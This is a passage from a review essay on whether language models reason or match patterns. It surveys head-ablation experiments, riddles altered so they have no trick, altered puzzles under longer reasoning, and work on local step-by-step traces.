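1. They wrote six variants of each scene. Three changed the relation and so the right answer, for instance from "north of" to "south of". The other three changed something irrelevant, such as the painting to a mountain.
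2. They ran the model on the original scene but replaced one head's activity with its activity on a variant.
3. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one.

An attention head is content-sensitive if swapping the painting for a mountain changes the preference more than swapping north for south does, and structure-sensitive if the reverse is true. Gemma had heads of both kinds.

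The researchers then switched off heads by setting their output to zero. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off the most structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models they tested this way. Content-sensitive heads also mattered more for getting the answer right, so they were not simply a source of mistakes.

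Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that everyday causal reasoning in people also relies heavily on pattern matching. The evidence about the models is fairly direct, but switching off content-sensitive heads could also deprive later, more abstract processing of its input, because these heads tend to be in earlier layers. The paper describes no comparison with switching off random heads from the same layers. Several structure-sensitive heads might also do the same job, in which case switching off a few would change little.

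The conclusion about people is less secure, because only the language models had parts switched off. Language models learn to predict what people write, so they could reproduce human errors without sharing the process behind them. Studdiford and Lupyan don't claim that people lack abstract causal models, and they point out that someone who gets the painting question wrong can reconsider and see the mistake.

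The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, are the hardest to classify as pattern matchers or abstract reasoners. They resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people make, and the researchers could not inspect their internal activity. Studdiford and Lupyan guess that these models also match patterns but have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task. The study didn't test the same model with and without written reasoning, so it can't show what the reasoning contributed, though DeepSeek-R1 did write longer traces for scenes that people found harder.

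### Riddles without a trick

On some tests, people and models fail in opposite ways. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no puzzle. They gave both versions to nine models and 100 adults, and accepted any logically valid answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

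| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Adults | 50.5 | 80.5 |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Memorization of the original riddles was at least partly responsible. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to complete the text word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

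Looking for a trick may be reasonable, since questions that sound like riddles nearly always have one. Fascendini and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether this is called pattern matching or rational inference from the form of a question, because either way the models did not check whether the question needed a trick. This seems right for most of the models tested, but Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal answer.

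None of the nine models ran in a reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore shows how the models respond more or less immediately, not how they perform after reasoning at length.

### Whether longer reasoning helps with altered puzzles

Two studies of older models looked at reasoning on altered puzzles and got opposite results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed 25 familiar puzzles in 149 ways. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Gemini and Claude models showed smaller differences in the same direction. But each comparison was between two different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

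Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, could turn the longer reasoning on and off in the same model. On 80 puzzles with a change that made them trivial, it mostly did harm:

| Model | Long reasoning off | Long reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step in both cases, so the comparison is between shorter and longer traces. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so there will never be more than two rabbits. A reasoning model reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence for a growing rabbit population instead.

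In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the familiar solution took up more and more of the text as the reasoning went on. Cutting the reasoning short therefore helped on altered competition math problems, where Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% when the researchers made it answer after 2,000 tokens. On the original problems, the same limit lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 28.7%. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often found the right solution to an easy puzzle early and then explored wrong ones.

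Some of these failures may occur because a strange condition in a familiar problem looks like a typo and the model silently corrects it, as many users would want. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The intended answer is zero. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and correctly calculated 3/4 for that version. When Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the altered math problems contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording. Misreading the task therefore explains some of the errors, but many remained.

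### From recognition to step-by-step reasoning

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue that pattern matching and reasoning are two ends of a range, whereas these studies treat them as alternatives. A model can learn to reason step by step if a short stretch of recent text is enough to choose the next token, but its inference is closer to pattern recognition if it has to take in a long stretch at once. The training data largely determine which it learns.

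Take the equation −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One trace writes out the new equation after every operation:

- −4(2x + 13) = −132
- 2x + 13 = 33
- 2x = 20
- x = 10

In one trace, each line follows from the line before, so the model can ignore everything earlier. Another trace only names the operations: subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2. The model must then apply all four to the original equation in a single step to get the answer.

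Local steps are easier to learn because many long traces share the same short transitions. Suppose that a trace has six lines, that each line is one of ten possibilities, and that any line can follow any other. There are a million possible traces but only 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 transitions between neighboring lines. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the expected number of random examples needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all traces is at most

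number of transitions / ε

A trace is covered once each of its transitions has appeared in some example. The bound for covering 95% of the million traces is 500 / 0.05, or 10,000 examples. This may also explain why DataAlchemy's models failed on an unseen pair of operations, which required a transition missing from their training data.

To test the account, Nadgir and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 50,000 equations. When trained to write out the resulting equation after every operation, it solved 97.3% of new equations. When trained to write only the operations, it solved 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% it solved with no steps at all. On questions about where a character in a story would look for an object, a model that kept a running record of who believed what reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for a model that retold the story at similar length without this record.

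The researchers also disturbed the traces by sometimes replacing the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. The random operation doesn't change the solution, but a model that follows its steps has to undo it. The model that wrote out every equation now got fewer answers right than the one that wrote only operations. The operations-only model was more robust because its answers depended less on its steps. Even without disturbances, 16.6% of its right answers followed a wrong derivation. Robustness to a disturbed trace is therefore a poor sign of inference, although robustness to irrelevant changes in the question is a good one.

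Larger models seem to rely mostly on local steps too. Nadgir and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the question and the latest part of their trace, about a tenth of its usual length. Both kept roughly 90% of their normal accuracy on school math and 80% on harder math. However, the question was always visible, so a step could still draw on more than the latest text.

This definition concerns how steps depend on one another, not whether they are valid. Reciting the alphabet is an extremely local process, since each letter depends only on the one before, but nobody would call it inference. Conversely, a scientist who notices that three scattered results fit a single cause uses a lot of context at once. A model's ability to pick a decisive experiment from a long record could likewise be near the recognition end of the range and still be impressive. If the model first writes down which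 causes the record rules out, choosing the next test becomes more local.

### What failures and excuses can prove

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest, based on failures on altered puzzles, that models may be pattern matchers rather than genuine reasoners. When a small, irrelevant change reverses a model's answer, the answer depended on something the model should have ignored. This is good evidence about how the model handled that problem, but weaker evidence about what it does elsewhere. It is weaker still as evidence about language models in general, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the altered riddles show.

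Sensitivity to content doesn't prove that a system doesn't reason. If it did, the people who were right about the coffee and wrong about the stew would not reason either. But human failures don't show that models reason, and people don't fail every test that models fail. Adults did much better than most models on the altered riddles. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it wrong to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, while the models rated both as wrong. More generally, when changing a few words altered the meaning of a moral scenario, people's ratings shifted, but those of four older models hardly did. Models can therefore respond too little to changes in meaning, as well as too much to irrelevant changes in wording.

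Defenders of a hidden ability argue instead that a language model might have an abstract causal model that it doesn't always use, just as a person who makes a mistake in a long sum may still know how to add. Studdiford and Lupyan answer that people's errors were too consistent and predictable to be slips. But someone who misreads a question in the same way each time will also make consistent errors, so their answer is not decisive.

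Still, some failures must be able to count against the idea of a hidden ability. Its defenders have to say in advance what is getting in the way, and performance should improve when someone removes the obstacle. For example, Qwen3.5-27B judged causal claims much better when Sun and colleagues' form made it write the graph down before answering. The reminder about typos also helped, but less. An ability that appears only after someone supplies the missing facts or steps is harder to credit to the model.

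### Where the dispute is about a word

Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same results, because whether abstract pattern matching counts as inference is mostly a matter of definition. Critics often reserve "reasoning" for a process that ignores content entirely. Studdiford and Lupyan see pattern matching as the way neural networks normally solve problems, and argue that it suits everyday life, where details usually matter. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) supports this view with evidence that models can often recover the meaning of a passage from its structure when nonsense has replaced its words, so a pattern can be quite abstract. In a 2026 seminar abstract with the same title, Lupyan calls pattern matching the "key ingredient" of real intelligence rather than an alternative to it.

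Other questions can be answered whatever the definition: which changes to a problem reverse a model's answer, whether a longer reasoning trace makes a reversal more or less likely, and which parts of the network the answer depends on. These questions are largely unanswered for the strongest current models. Researchers could test such a model on Studdiford and Lupyan's scenes with different amounts of reasoning and check whether swapping coffee for stew still has an effect. They would also need access to the model's internal activity to find out why.

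Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, make progress without settling the definition by predicting in advance where pattern matching should stop working. Their experiments agree with the prediction across different network designs and a twentyfold range of model sizes. One obstacle to pattern matching arises when a variable affects the result by more than one path. Chain-of-thought training reduced the amount of data the models needed but did not remove this obstacle. Causal systems often have such multiple paths. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure both directly and by reducing weight, and a model has to combine both effects to predict what the drug will do.
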